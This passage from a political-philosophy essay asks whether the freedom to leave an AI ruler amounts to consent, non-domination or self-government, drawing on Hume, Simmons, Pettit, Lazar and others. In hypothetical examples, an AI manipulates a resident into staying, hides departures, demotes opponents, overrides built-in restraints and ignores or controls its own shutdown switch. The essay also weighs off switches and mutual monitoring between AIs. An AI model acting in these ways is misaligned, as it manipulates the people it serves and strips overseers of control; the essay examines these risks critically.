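Departures might also hurt an AI because it wants others to think well of it. If the harm to its reputation from an angry departure counted as 1, L would rise from 0.1 to 1.1, just enough to make it give way. This works only if someone whose opinion it values learns why people are leaving. The Culture's Minds care what other Minds think and could all see one another when the Peace Faction left, but the majority still went to war. A single AI that ruled everywhere would have no equals to impress, only its own citizens, who would learn about the departures mostly from the AI.

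Concern for reputation can also have bad effects. East Germany cared a great deal about its image, which led one newspaper to sneer at the people who had left. An AI could protect its reputation by keeping departures quiet or persuading everyone that only cranks leave. It might also make concessions to a famous novelist who threatened to leave but not to an unknown farmer who did the same.

A modest AI might take departures seriously even if nobody else is watching, because it knows it can be wrong about people. Suppose it bans private cars in a town and expects 2% of the residents to move away, but 15% do. The AI then has good evidence that it underestimated how much they minded, because they gave up their homes and neighbours rather than just answering a survey. It might lift the ban even though it doesn't need any of the people who left. But they can't make it reconsider, and a more confident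 AI might conclude that they had made a mistake.

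## Whether staying amounts to consent

However an AI ruler responds to the people who leave, most people in a comfortable society will stay. According to the consent claim, their staying gives the AI the right to rule them. The argument has three steps:

1. People agree to be ruled if they know that they may leave and what staying means, can bear the cost of leaving, and stay.
2. The citizens of some benevolent AI know all this, could bear the cost, and stay.
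3. So they have agreed to be ruled.

If staying amounts to consent, the AI rules with its citizens' agreement, which answers Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss. This argument doesn't apply to the humanoids' subjects, because they can't leave, but it might apply to the citizens of the Culture.

### Socrates and Locke

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito wants to help him escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens arguing against it. They say that any adult Athenian who dislikes the city may move to a colony or another state and take his goods with him. Anyone who has seen how Athens runs its courts and public affairs, and still stays, "has entered into an implied contract" to obey.

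The Laws have a good case against Socrates in particular, because he has had many chances to leave Athens and has firmly turned them down. He is about seventy, and apart from military service he has left the city only once, to see some games. He often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete but never moved to either. At his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty, but he said he would rather die.

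But the Laws also say they gave Socrates "the alternative of obeying or convincing us". Athenian citizens could speak and vote in the assembly, so he had voice as well as exit. If he agreed to anything, he agreed to live in a city he helped to govern. An AI that lets people leave but keeps the final say offers them much less.

John Locke made tacit consent famous in 1689. He held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. But hardly anyone had ever sworn to obey one, so he looked for consent in ordinary behaviour. In his view, a person consents by owning land, lodging in a house or travelling on the highway, or even by "the very being of anyone within the territories of that government".

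In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the political philosopher A. John Simmons objects that people cannot consent by accident. A traveller who uses a road doesn't usually mean to accept anyone's authority by doing so. Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with other possible reasons to obey, such as gratitude for the roads or fairness to the people who keep the rules. This mistake is especially tempting when an AI provides everything. Its citizens may well owe it thanks, but they don't agree to be governed by it just by accepting a house.

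### The sleeping passenger

The best-known reply to Locke is *Of the Original Contract* (1748), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume asks whether a poor peasant can freely choose to leave his country if he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He writes that we might as well say a man on a ship freely consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, although somebody carried him on while he slept and he could leave only by jumping into the ocean.

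Hume also objects that, even where leaving is easy, staying can express consent only if people believe their allegiance is up to them. Most people think they owe allegiance to their government because they were born under it, so they have never thought of themselves as choosing it.

He also imagines people who leave home to settle an uninhabited region, hoping to recover their natural freedom. Their prince would still claim them as subjects. Staying can hardly count as agreeing to someone's rule if leaving would not have ended it. So residents of Tegmark's sectors may consent to the rules of their own sector by not moving to another, but they don't consent to the AI, which governs all of them.

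Hume thought the truest tacit consent was that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. Jacob in *Manna* fits this description because he reads and signs the nine principles before he flies to Australia. In this respect, his consent is better than that of anyone born there. But he signed to get out of a windowless dormitory, so his choice was not much freer than that of the man in Hume's ship example, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

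The political philosopher John Rawls compared leaving a state with leaving a church. Someone who loses their faith can leave the church and go on living in the same street, so freedom of conscience makes a church's authority voluntary for those who stay. Rawls denied that a right to emigrate does the same for a state's authority, because emigrants have to give up the society and culture in which they grew up, and they usually come under another state as soon as they arrive.

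### Silence at a board meeting

Simmons accepts tacit consent in some cases. In his example, a company chairman announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. The members consent by keeping quiet, and they now have to turn up on Tuesday.

The members' silence counts as consent because it meets five conditions. They know that the chairman is asking for their consent. They have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it. They can tell when that time is over. Objecting is reasonably easy, and it won't have extremely bad consequences for them. If the chairman asked anyone who objected to cut off an arm, silence would not show consent. But a member who kept quiet because he wanted a lift to the station afterwards would still have consented.

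Hardly any citizen of a modern state has faced a choice like this, because officials don't ask them to make one. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought residence could become a sign of consent if the choice were made clear. Simmons considers a formal procedure, with help for people too poor to emigrate, but still doubts that staying would amount to consent. Most people value their home, family and friends above all, and they can't take these with them. Losing them may be a disaster, "if only a small one", which could be enough to violate his last condition.

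*Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* similarly concludes that tacit consent in general meets the conditions for being binding only in unusual cases. A rich and well-meaning AI could try to create such a case.

### If leaving cost very little

Suppose an AI governs a space habitat of a million people. It asks each resident on their twenty-fifth birthday, and every ten years afterwards, whether they accept its authority. Anyone who says no gets a house, tools and medical machines in a human-run settlement an hour away. They can move back within a year if they dislike it, and can visit the habitat whenever they want. The AI has no authority over the settlement and doesn't follow them there.

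Most of the objections to tacit consent fail here. The residents know they have a choice, so Hume's point about people who never thought of choosing doesn't apply. They don't need savings or a foreign language to leave, and they would lose much less contact with family and friends. Sharp, writing on the right to emigrate, notes that leaving a state's territory need not mean breaking social ties, and someone in the settlement could easily have dinner with her mother every Sunday. For most residents, leaving would be about as painful as moving to the next town, though a man who looks after his sick brother every night might still find it too hard to go.

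The consent claim is much more plausible in a world of plenty than in any existing country. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that most people in liberal democracies already consent by staying. His first example is a port terminal in Barbados with a sign saying that anyone who enters consents to a search. He went in to get to the city, not to consent, but he knew what the sign said and so did consent. He thinks people who don't know that staying counts as acceptance also consent if they could reasonably have worked it out.

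To answer Hume's objection about the ship, Puryear borrows an example from Locke. A man wakes in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He can't get out, but he is glad to be there, so he stays willingly. Puryear thinks most Americans likewise stay in the United States mainly because they want to live there, not because they can't leave.

The residents may be staying voluntarily, but that doesn't show that they accept the authority of whoever locked the door. Puryear also separates voluntariness from acceptance, and relies on people knowing, or being in a position to know, that staying counts as consent. But staying counts as consent only if someone had the right to make it count. The authorities in Barbados could attach a condition to entering the terminal because they already had the right to control it. The AI can't assume a right to set conditions for living in the habitat,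 since the residents' consent was supposed to give it that right.

The locked room also raises a problem for basing consent on exit. If wanting to stay is enough, contented people in a sealed city consent just as much as people who have a spaceship they could leave in. The spaceship matters because staying when they could leave gives everyone else some evidence that they want to stay. The strength of that evidence depends on where their wish to stay came from.

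### Loyalty that the ruler produced

In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws of Athens tell Socrates that he should also obey them because they brought him up and educated him. But that upbringing casts some doubt on his agreement to obey. If a ruler has created people's loyalty, their decision to stay may be due more to the ruler's skill than to their own judgement.

In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar describes how search engines, social networks and chatbots already shape what people believe and want. They can also steer people by making some options easier and others harder, adjusting to each person's reactions. An AI that raises people from birth could influence them far more, although some of that influence would be harmless or even useful.

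Hanna, for example, lives in the habitat and will soon turn twenty-five. Her school taught her the habitat's history, including the AI's mistakes, and made her argue both for leaving and for staying. This education leaves her better able to decide. When she says she is thinking of leaving, the AI tries to persuade her to stay by telling her, truthfully, that its own doctors would have saved two people who died in the settlement last year. She can check the figures and reply that some things matter more to her than safety.

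The AI also knows that she is lonely and easily attracted to cellists. Three months before her birthday, it gives the flat next door to a charming cellist and doesn't tell either of them why. They fall in love and she stays. This is manipulation, even if they are happy together for sixty years.

Puryear accepts that people don't stay voluntarily if someone has brainwashed them. He suggests that such manipulation characteristically bypasses a person's reason and leaves them insensitive to things that ought to count. The fear of the outside that the founders of Diaspar instilled fits this description, but Hanna's case doesn't. Her ability to reason is intact, and being in love is a good reason to stay. The AI arranged for her to have that reason, much as CelestAI arranges people's lives until they agree to upload.

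A better test may be whether the AI could tell Hanna what it had done without spoiling the effect. She can know everything about her school's curriculum and the deaths in the settlement and still find them relevant. If she learned about the cellist, she would probably be furious and might leave. The test isn't perfect, because an AI could also have raised her not to mind.

Defenders of the consent claim can reply that every society shapes its members' attachments. Puryear mentions American children who pledge allegiance to the flag, sing the anthem and learn to revere the founding documents. Nobody chooses their first language or which place feels like home. If an attachment that other people helped form could never support consent, hardly anyone could consent to anything, including marriage.

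This is right but incomplete. Hanna's fondness for the habitat isn't worthless just because she grew up there. But human children are usually shaped by parents, teachers, friends and books with conflicting views, and none of the people involved can predict how a child will turn out, just as Athens couldn't predict that Socrates, whom it educated, would become a persistent critic of the city.

Lazar explains that algorithmic systems differ from other forms of influence because they can adapt to each person and still reach billions. Laws, customs and languages shape whole populations, but they change slowly and nobody fully controls them. A go-between such as Iago in *Othello* can adapt to each victim but can deceive only a few people at a time. A superintelligence that also ran the schools could shape each person, across a whole population, to a degree that no human government ever has.

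Even a scrupulous AI could not avoid influencing how many residents leave. Suppose it has to choose between two history courses, both accurate and fair. It predicts that 2% of the habitat's residents will leave after taking the first and 20% after taking the second, perhaps because the second spends more time on the pleasures of pioneer life. By choosing a course, the AI in effect chooses whether 20,000 or 200,000 people will go, and neither course is neutral. Lazar finds a similar problem in online platforms, whose designers have to decide what to make possible and cannot leave things as nature made them.

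The AI could let others write the course. If parents wrote half and people from the settlement wrote the rest, Hanna's loyalty would be less obviously the AI's work, and her staying would be better evidence that she agreed. But the AI would have to give up its final say over education, which is one of the most important common affairs.

### Lazar's case against easy exit

Lazar writes mainly about the power of today's technology companies and their systems, but he also imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual society whose software makes it impossible to break the rules. If someone there tries to assault a neighbour, the attempt fails. Lazar argues that the designers would still need a right to decide what people can and can't do. He holds that anyone who governs has to justify what they use their power for, how they use it, and why they should be the one to have it. In his words, "Benevolent,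 procedurally legitimate authoritarianism remains authoritarian". A kind AI might use its power for very good ends and still be unable to justify being the one to have it.

He then considers the objection that none of this matters if people can easily leave one platform for another. He gives three replies.

Lazar's first point is about decisions that affect everybody. If 990,000 residents of the habitat accept the AI's control of the air supply, the other 10,000 will breathe the same air whether they accept it or not. If those 10,000 say yes to get some small benefit that comes with agreeing, they show only that they prefer the benefit to going without. Lazar also thinks that when people can enjoy a good only together, the authority to manage it should come from the group rather than from individuals one by one. Moving to the settlement would get the 10,000 away from the AI's air supply but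 wouldn't give them any influence over it.

Staying gives a ruler authority only if people have a reasonable alternative. Choosing between two awful governments doesn't authorise either of them. Lazar argues that a reasonable alternative must itself govern for good ends, by fair procedures and with proper authority, so the appeal to exit depends on an account of what makes a government legitimate. He adds that if the option to leave were enough to give a ruler authority, a bad ruler could take advantage of a good one. A careless AI might say that its citizens had accepted its carelessness because they could have moved to the conscientious AI next door.

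The habitat can meet this condition if the settlement is well run and its people govern themselves. If the only alternative were another AI that nobody had authorised, Hanna's staying would not give the first AI any authority.

The third reply would hold even if the settlement were a model democracy. Those who appeal to exit treat interference with people's freedom as the main thing wrong with unauthorised power. Lazar is equally concerned with relational equality (people living together as moral equals) and collective self-determination. A ruler who says "take it or leave it" offers neither, because people can refuse the whole arrangement, but those who accept it remain subordinates and have no part in deciding its terms.

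Adults sometimes choose to be subordinates. A man who enters a monastery promises to obey the abbot, and it would be rather condescending to tell him his promise doesn't count. The same may be true of a resident who has tried the settlement for a year and prefers the AI. But the monk usually remains a citizen of a country whose government he can help choose, while the AI's residents have no other government. Their choice may mean that the AI does them no wrong by ruling them, but it doesn't make them the AI's equals or give them a share in its decisions.

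Lazar would rather infer endorsement from a lack of resistance than from staying. He thinks that if people can challenge their rulers, in elections and outside them, without great personal sacrifice, and they decline to do so, this implies some acceptance. Cíbik's *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (2022) likewise proposes defining tacit consent as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. The great advantage of this definition is that people can refuse consent without giving up their homes.

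A lack of protest is weaker evidence of consent if the ruler controls whether dissent has any effect. Hardly anyone in "The Evitable Conflict" openly opposes the Machines, because hardly anyone knows that they rule and the Machines quietly demote those who obstruct them. In Pre-Emptopolis, people could resist only in ways that the designers had allowed. An AI that can make people want to stay can presumably also make them reluctant to protest.

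Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person can rebut. On this reading, an AI could open a register for residents who want to stay in the habitat but don't accept the AI's authority. If 10,000 people signed, the AI could hardly claim their consent. But it would still have to decide how much air everyone gets, so it would go on ruling them without their consent.

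### Permission to rule

Suppose Hanna's consent is as good as consent can be. She has had a fair education, nobody has sent her a cellist, and she has spent a year in the settlement and liked it well enough. On her birthday, she tells the AI that she accepts its authority.

For Simmons, consenting in the strict sense means giving someone else a right to act where normally only you may act, and taking on an obligation not to interfere. One of his examples is letting a friend manage your finances. If Hanna did this, her friend could sell her shares without stealing. But she would have less control over her money, and if she kept cancelling the sales, he could fairly complain that she had broken their agreement.

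Her consent to the AI would work in the same way. She could no longer complain that it governed her without permission, an achievement few human governments can match. But she would have no more say than before over the air supply, the schools or the number of new residents. If all her neighbours consented too, the AI would have a million separate permissions, but the residents would still not have made any decision together. Hanna could withdraw her permission in ten years by moving to the settlement, but the AI would go on governing everyone else as it thought best.

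## Whether people who may leave a kind ruler govern themselves

Hanna's permission doesn't limit what the AI can do to her, but her ability to leave might. If the AI treated her badly, she could reach the settlement within the hour, so it seems odd to say she lives at its mercy. This is the non-domination claim, and it is based on a tradition in which what rulers could do matters more than what they actually do.

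### The kindly master

Republicanism is a tradition that runs from ancient Rome to the American Revolution and owes much of its recent revival to Philip Pettit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains it with the example of a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone and never whips him, but could at any moment. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes with you, this slave would be fairly free, and he would become freer as he learned to keep his master in a good mood. Republicans find both conclusions absurd, because everything he does depends on his master's permission. They also consider a colony unfree even if its empire hardly bothers to govern it. In 1769, Joseph Priestley wrote of the American colonies that a power able to make them pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

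In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) argues that freedom means not being subject to the will of anyone, "even a benevolent other". He compares a choice to a row of open doors and asks whether a doorkeeper could shut them. If so, people walk through only because the doorkeeper lets them. By this standard, a ruler's kindness doesn't make his subjects free. The remedy is to curb his power or make them less dependent on him, and a right to leave does the latter.

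The political theorist Frank Lovett argues in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions hold together. The weaker party depends on the relationship, which Lovett measures by how much it would lose by leaving. The stronger party has more power over the weaker than the weaker has over it. And the stronger party can use its power arbitrarily, because no publicly known rules or procedures reliably constrain it.

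Suppose that Hanna once had to give up medicine, friends and a home for good to leave the habitat, and now she only has to take a short train ride. Easier exit has made her much less dependent on the AI. But the AI is still vastly more powerful than she is, and it can still arbitrarily change the rules about air, schools or housing overnight.

Since Lovett requires all three conditions for domination, removing one could be enough to prevent it. A shopkeeper may be rude and set any price he likes, but nobody would say he dominates a customer who can walk into the shop next door. If leaving the AI were that easy, the non-domination claim would be largely right. But a generous ruler makes itself hard to leave, as the kibbutz did. The AI also runs the train, so unlike the shopkeeper, it can stop people from leaving. Hanna's dependence is low because the AI keeps it low, so the AI still controls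 whether she can leave.

Lovett and Pettit also disagree about how to make power less arbitrary. Lovett thinks reliable public rules can be enough, so an AI that could not depart from its published rules might not dominate anyone, even if no one had voted for those rules. Pettit wants the people subject to power to share control of it, and only his version comes close to self-government.

### A market in rulers

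Most republicans have relied on voice to check power. Pettit's favourite illustration is a friend who holds the key to your drinks cupboard and whom you have told to return it only at a day's notice. When he refuses you a drink, he interferes with you on your own terms. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, replies that instructions would hardly be necessary if you could choose among many competing key-keepers and drop any who let you down. He thinks exit can restrain husbands, employers and governments in the same way, provided that the law allows people to leave, they can afford to, and the abuser loses something when they do.

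For governments, Taylor borrows a model that the economist Charles Tiebout published in 1956. In the model, many towns offer different taxes and services, and fully informed residents move freely between them. If a mayor demands bribes, the residents soon leave. Taylor's historical example is the Great Migration of black Americans out of the segregated South. Some Southern states and cities cracked down on lynching and improved schools to keep their cheap labour, though he grants that votes and court decisions have done more than moving to end such oppression.

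Taylor accepts Hirschman's warning that the people best able to complain may leave first. In the United States, about half of college graduates leave their birth state by age thirty, compared with 17% of high school dropouts. But if leaving becomes cheap enough, the most vulnerable can also leave, or threaten to, and they may end up safer than if nobody could leave. He therefore proposes vouchers to help poor people move to another city. A rich AI could easily pay the whole cost of moving.

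It would have more trouble meeting the condition that departures hurt the ruler. Taylor's towns depend on their residents' taxes, whereas an AI that hardly needs people can let them leave without changing anything, as the game between a citizen and a government showed. Taylor also confines his argument mostly to towns and regions. He thinks leaving a country is too hard to restrain its government much, and that exit between towns works only because voters control a national government that keeps movement free and helps the poor to move. An AI that rules everywhere would replace that national government, so voters would no longer control the government that Taylor's market depends on.

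In *Voting with Your Feet*, Warren (2011) defends exit on democratic grounds. He takes democracy to mean including people in the decisions that may affect them, and theorists have mostly assumed that this requires membership and a voice. Warren argues that being able to leave can empower people with little effort, especially those nobody listens to. He is thinking more of organisations such as parties and associations than of states, and Taylor reports that Warren is very sceptical about emigration as a check on government. A party has a reason to listen to its members because those who resign take their subscriptions and votes with them, but a resident who leaves the AI usually gives it no such reason.

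### Three kind masters

Some philosophers think nobody could ever be free by the republican standard. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) imagines a slave with three masters. No master could interfere with him alone, but any two could do it together. Simpson argues that although all three are kind and leave him in peace, they still dominate him, because he needs their joint permission to do as he likes and would be wise to stay on good terms with them. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. Your neighbours could overpower you if enough of them joined forces, and so could the people who protect you from them.

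Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on other people's virtue. A defender of AI rule can use this conclusion to argue that people have always lived at the mercy of others who were mostly decent, and that a superintelligence with an excellent character would be an improvement.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her together, but even if two of them wanted to, neither would know about the other, and they would have no agreed time or place. Lovett and Pettit deny that such a pair dominates her, because a group dominates someone only if it is a "capable team", which could act as soon as its members wished to. If each white customer in a café in the segregated South knew that the others would help to throw out a black customer, they were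 a capable team, and they dominated him even while they let him drink his coffee. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks that republicans are too vague about how much protection they require for anyone to say definitely whether freedom as they define it is possible.

Lovett and Pettit's reply preserves the jogger's freedom but not that of an AI's subjects. A single superintelligence needs no accomplice or meeting place, so only its own wishes stop it from interfering. Simpson's conclusion is more favorable to rule by AI, but he suspects that the real wrong between master and slave is subordination rather than a loss of freedom. An AI's subjects would also be subordinates, however virtuous the AI was.

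### When a group may secede

People who leave the AI's territory are further from its reach, and according to the refuge claim they can govern themselves. Someone who leaves alone usually ends up under another government, so the claim depends mainly on groups that leave together. Philosophers disagree about when a group may leave without the ruler's agreement.

Allen Buchanan's *Secession* (1991) was the first book-length philosophical treatment of the subject. He came to defend a remedial right to secede, under which secession, like revolution, needs a serious grievance. A group may secede if the state violates its members' basic human rights on a large scale, has unjustly annexed its territory, or keeps breaking an agreement to let it run its own affairs. Christopher Wellman's *A Theory of Secession* (2005) requires no grievance. It allows a group to leave as long as both the group and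 the remaining state can do the essential work of a state, such as keeping the peace and protecting people's rights.

A benevolent AI would give its subjects few grounds to claim Buchanan's remedial right to secede, which requires a grave injustice. It tortures nobody, keeps its agreements, and may have taken power without conquering anyone. Its subjects could argue that ruling them without giving them a vote is itself a grave injustice, but this is far less severe than the massacres that make the remedial right so persuasive. Buchanan also allows a group to leave if the state consents or its constitution permits it, which might cover the Culture's factions, but the group would then have the right because the ruler had granted it.

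They would have a strong case under Wellman's theory. The AI could manage without them, and they would only have to govern themselves adequately, even if the AI would govern them better. A colony with courts and hospitals as good as those of a present-day democracy should qualify, though some members would die of diseases the AI could have cured.

Buchanan worries that a broad right to secede gives states a reason to keep regions weak, since a region that learns to run itself may want to leave. This problem is serious when an AI ruler also runs the schools, because it could make secession impossible by teaching nobody medicine or engineering. But the remedial right has an odd consequence too, since an AI could keep everyone forever by treating them well. Anyone who thinks self-government matters even under a good ruler will probably prefer Wellman's theory, although someone who doubts that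 it matters could fairly say the theory assumes what it ought to prove.

### Dissenters and neighbours

When Virginia left the United States in 1861, many people in its western counties wanted to stay. They formed the state of West Virginia, which included some counties that had voted to leave the Union. Any border would have left some people on the side they didn't want.

People who secede from an AI would have the same difficulty. Suppose a valley of 10,000 people votes by 7,000 to 3,000 to leave. If the 3,000 live close together, they can stay with the AI, and Wellman's theory would support them. If they live scattered among the others, each household has to move or accept the new government. Children born later would face the same choice, and some may wish the valley had stayed with the AI.

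The AI could promise to fetch anyone who wants to come back. This would help a girl whose family won't let her leave, like the girls Okin worried about, but the valley would then be independent only where the AI saw no reason to step in. Archipelago's central government has the same power over its islands. If the AI promised never to intervene, the girl would depend entirely on her neighbours. It seems reasonable for the valley to give up some independence for her sake, much as many democracies accept the rulings of an international human rights court. But those democracies signed a treaty and can withdraw from it, whereas the valley might have no choice.

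Some of the AI's decisions would also still affect people who left. It might cool the climate to protect coastal cities while farmers in the valley wanted a longer summer. It might decide which asteroids to deflect, or forbid anyone within reach to build another superintelligence. Norway is in a milder version of this position, since it applies most of the European Union's single-market rules without a vote on them. It does so under an agreement it can cancel with a year's notice, while the farmers would have no way to opt out of a change to the climate.

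A joint council with seats for the valley and the AI could decide such matters. The people who left would then have more say over the AI than those who stayed, who have no seats. Taylor assigns the national government the effects that spill over from one town to another, and at that level people have to rely on voice. Most people can't move away from a shared climate, so they need a vote or some other way to influence decisions about it.

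Even if the valley shared nothing with the AI, it would still have a very strong neighbour. Simpson discusses a gentle giant, invented by the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who could crush anyone but spends his days foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates people without making them less free, a combination Pettit can't accept. On either view, the villagers near him hold their own meetings, make their own laws and carry them out. That is self-government in the ordinary sense, and many small countries have practised it beside an empire. The refuge claim is true to that extent, as long as the giant leaves the villagers alone.

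### Choosing the rules and making them

Most people would stay, and they might govern themselves by choosing among the communities the AI offers. The strongest case for this comes from the law professor Ilya Somin. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New "The Week" Article*, he names the "near-powerlessness of the individual voter" as one of the worst flaws of American democracy. By one estimate, the average American had about a one in sixty million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. People who vote with their feet, as Somin calls it, nearly always get the result they chose, so they have good reason to learn about the alternatives, while a voter loses almost nothing by staying ignorant.

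Somin's argument needs two premises to show that people who stay govern themselves. The first is that moving determines which rules a person lives under. The second is that people govern themselves when their own choices determine which rules they live under.

The premise about moving is true of rules that differ from place to place, but a person can only choose among the places that exist. If the AI offers forty towns and none has human teachers, moving won't get her a human teacher. In a market, somebody might found a forty-first town, though Taylor admits that starting a town is far harder than starting a business. An AI could make founding a town easy by giving land and machines to any hundred people who asked. The premise would then hold for a great many rules, but not for those that apply in every town, such as the rule about who gets land.

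The premise about self-government is weaker. A tenant who picks a building that bans dogs has chosen to live under that rule, but the landlord made it and may drop it next year. The tenant controls only which landlord she has, and not even that if one landlord owns all the buildings. Carson points out in *Exit and Voice* that some things, such as workplaces, local power grids and shared housing, need a single policy however freely people can move. Unless these are run democratically, he argues, the owner decides and everyone else can "either submit or leave".

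Somin's defenders could answer that people who move do make the rules together. Suppose the AI promises to copy the rules of towns that grow and to change those of towns that shrink. After fifty years, millions of people's choices would have shaped the whole habitat. This influence would be real, and Lovett and Pettit describe something like it when they explain how shoppers affect prices. No single shopper can change a price, but shoppers together do, without sharing a purpose. Lovett and Pettit think voters are different because even bitter opponents share the aim of settling matters by democratic rules.

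Leaving and voting can produce different results. Suppose parents move to whichever town has the longest school day so that their children won't fall behind, and the AI then copies that town's timetable everywhere. Some parents now look for a town with an even longer day, and after a few rounds every child is in school until seven. None of the children has gained on the others, and no parent wanted such a long day. If the parents had met and voted, they could have agreed to end the school day at three.

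People may also change their minds when they talk. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, asked 28 residents of Montréal to rate and rank pictures of streets, and found that structured discussion brought their judgements closer on some criteria but did not end their disagreements. The study was small and concerned streets rather than laws, but a person who moves to a quieter street never has to hear why her neighbour liked the noise. The political theorist Richard Dagger, whom Taylor quotes, fears that very mobile people become "citizen-consumers" who shop for a city and leave professionals to run it.

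Somin can still say that a voter controls nothing either, and Simpson would agree, since an equal share of influence over a group is not control over what the group does. But self-government belongs to a group, and a voter takes part in it even when she loses. Foot voting instead lets each person live under rules that she likes but somebody else made, which may well be worth more to her.

### Who guarantees the way out

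All the benefits of exit depend on people remaining free to leave. If the AI is the only guarantor of that right, the right lasts only as long as the AI wishes. That could be a thousand years, but if the AI changed its mind, perhaps because an epidemic had killed more people than the settlement could bear to lose, nobody could force it to let people go.

By Pettit's test, people control their government only if their control would survive a change in the will of the government or of any other power that might protect them, such as an army or a foreign state. Naming a second guarantor to watch over the AI therefore doesn't make people self-governing, because they would then depend on the guarantor, and a guarantor strong enough to stop a superintelligence could also rule in its place. People who leave the Culture on their own depend on Contact for their freedom in the same way.

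Pettit ends the regress with the people. They are too many and too divided to run a government directly, but they can act together effectively in an emergency if each protester knows that others will join in. Lovett and Pettit admit that this fails where rulers intimidate people or where people have become too comfortable to care. A benevolent AI wouldn't need to intimidate people, but it might well make them comfortable. Even if people did care, a crowd could not frighten the AI as the crowd in Leipzig frightened the East German government.

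The AI's makers might instead build it so that it could not stop people from leaving. Simpson mentions that Pettit accepts an inner restraint if it disables someone, as a phobia does. A man who would like to rob the flat upstairs is no threat to it if he is too terrified of heights to climb there. An AI that was unable to touch a departing ship would be restrained in this way, but a mere promise not to touch it would not be enough. Williamson's Sledge built his own immunity into the humanoids, but it failed because they ranked it below their duty to protect people. A better design would give the restraint priority over every other aim and prevent the AI from removing it by redesigning itself. People would also need some way to check that the restraint was still there.

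### Three ways to secure it

Several independent AIs could watch one another, so that a ship held back by one might get help from the others. Suppose that each of three AIs has a one-in-ten chance of turning against the people who leave over a century, and that it takes two AIs to stop a ship. If the AIs go wrong independently, the chance that at least two will turn is about 3%. If they are copies of one system, they share the same flaws and would turn together, so the chance is 10%. Independence therefore matters more than the number of AIs, and AIs that learned from the same data or came from the same company might not be very independent.

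Several AIs could also agree to act together. The jogger is safe from most pairs of strangers because they can't find each other or settle on a plan. Three superintelligences could do both in a fraction of a second. They would be a capable team from the start, so their subjects would be in roughly the same position as Simpson's slave with three kind masters. Having several AIs would make it less likely that people were prevented from leaving, but they would still depend on a group of rulers instead of one.

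*Controlling their own means of survival* makes leavers less dependent without relying on any AI's goodwill. Taylor quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred customers is not absolutely dependent on any of them. Similarly, a settlement with its own seed, wells, workshops and doctors can survive if the AI stops its deliveries, and its people can refuse a bad bargain. But wells and workshops can't stop an AI from using force. The settlers would also have to keep practising their skills, and few of their children may want to spend ten years learning surgery if the AI's free clinic is an hour away.

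*A power to revise or shut down the AI* would help those who stay as well as those who go. Simpson notes that Pettit's conditions for popular control don't strictly require elections. It would be enough to have an accurate way to find out what people want, a process that gives everyone equal influence over policy, and a population ready to resist if the government ignores the result. An AI might do the first two better than any election. People would still need a way to resist, which an off switch might provide.

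Two works on a "Right to AI" develop part of this idea for present-day systems. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should have the power to shape and govern the AI that affects their lives, beyond a right to use it or to complain about particular decisions. They describe four levels of control. At the first, people are consumers who may fill in a survey. At the second, a company takes some of their feedback into account, and at the third, a government regulates on their behalf. At the fourth, citizens' assemblies and cooperatives decide what a system is for and what limits it must respect, with technical advice from experts. By this measure, an AI ruler that anticipated everyone's wishes perfectly would still treat them as consumers.

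Citizens without technical training can set the aims of a system. In a project that Mushkani and colleagues describe, donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped design an algorithm for distributing donations. When the designers tested it on past data, it sent more donations to poor areas with little access to food than human staff had. But the participants shared a fairly definite purpose, while a whole society has many conflicting purposes.

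Mushkani's later work adds safeguards for cities, including prohibitions, ways to challenge a decision, and contracts that make a system's authority expire unless the city renews it. Expiry is a clever rule because people who want to keep the system have to act, rather than those who want to end it. The habitat's AI might hold its powers for ten years and lose them unless the residents voted to extend them. Residents already answer a question about the AI's authority every ten years, but each answers separately, and the AI keeps governing regardless of what they say. A renewal vote would be a joint decision, and the AI would have to stop governing if it lost.

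A city that lets a contract for traffic software lapse can go back to ordinary traffic lights. The habitat's residents would be much worse off if the AI ran the air supply and they had three days' oxygen without it, because any threat to shut it down would also threaten their own lives. If they could run the pumps by hand for two years while they built a replacement, the vote would give them a real choice. The power to shut the AI down therefore gives people little protection unless they have the means to survive without it. They also need a physical way to carry out the decision, because an AI that controlled its own switch could ignore the result or persuade people to vote for renewal every time.

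A bare majority shouldn't be able to turn off a system that keeps the minority alive. It would usually be safer to let people revise the AI's instructions and to reserve complete shutdown for emergencies or very large majorities. If their revisions took effect, the people would have the final say over their common affairs. They would govern themselves without leaving, and the AI would be something like a brilliant civil servant instead of a ruler.

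### When the AI simply governs better

Someone could accept all this and still prefer AI rule. The philosopher Richard Arneson has argued that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, and that the best form of government is whichever produces the best results in the long run. If a human government ran the habitat's hospitals a little worse and 300 more people died each year as a result, it would be hard to justify those deaths to the families by appealing to the principle of self-government.

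Republicans can concede that freedom from domination is one good among others and can conflict with them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry does. The entry also mentions a community that regulates its members' lives down to the smallest detail by fair and public rules. Nobody there has arbitrary power, but most people would not want to live there. Children live under their parents' power and are usually better off for it. Even so, the law improved their position when it gave them rights against their parents, which suggests that a good relationship can become better when the stronger party has less arbitrary power. Similarly, an AI could keep running the hospitals and give up control of the schools.

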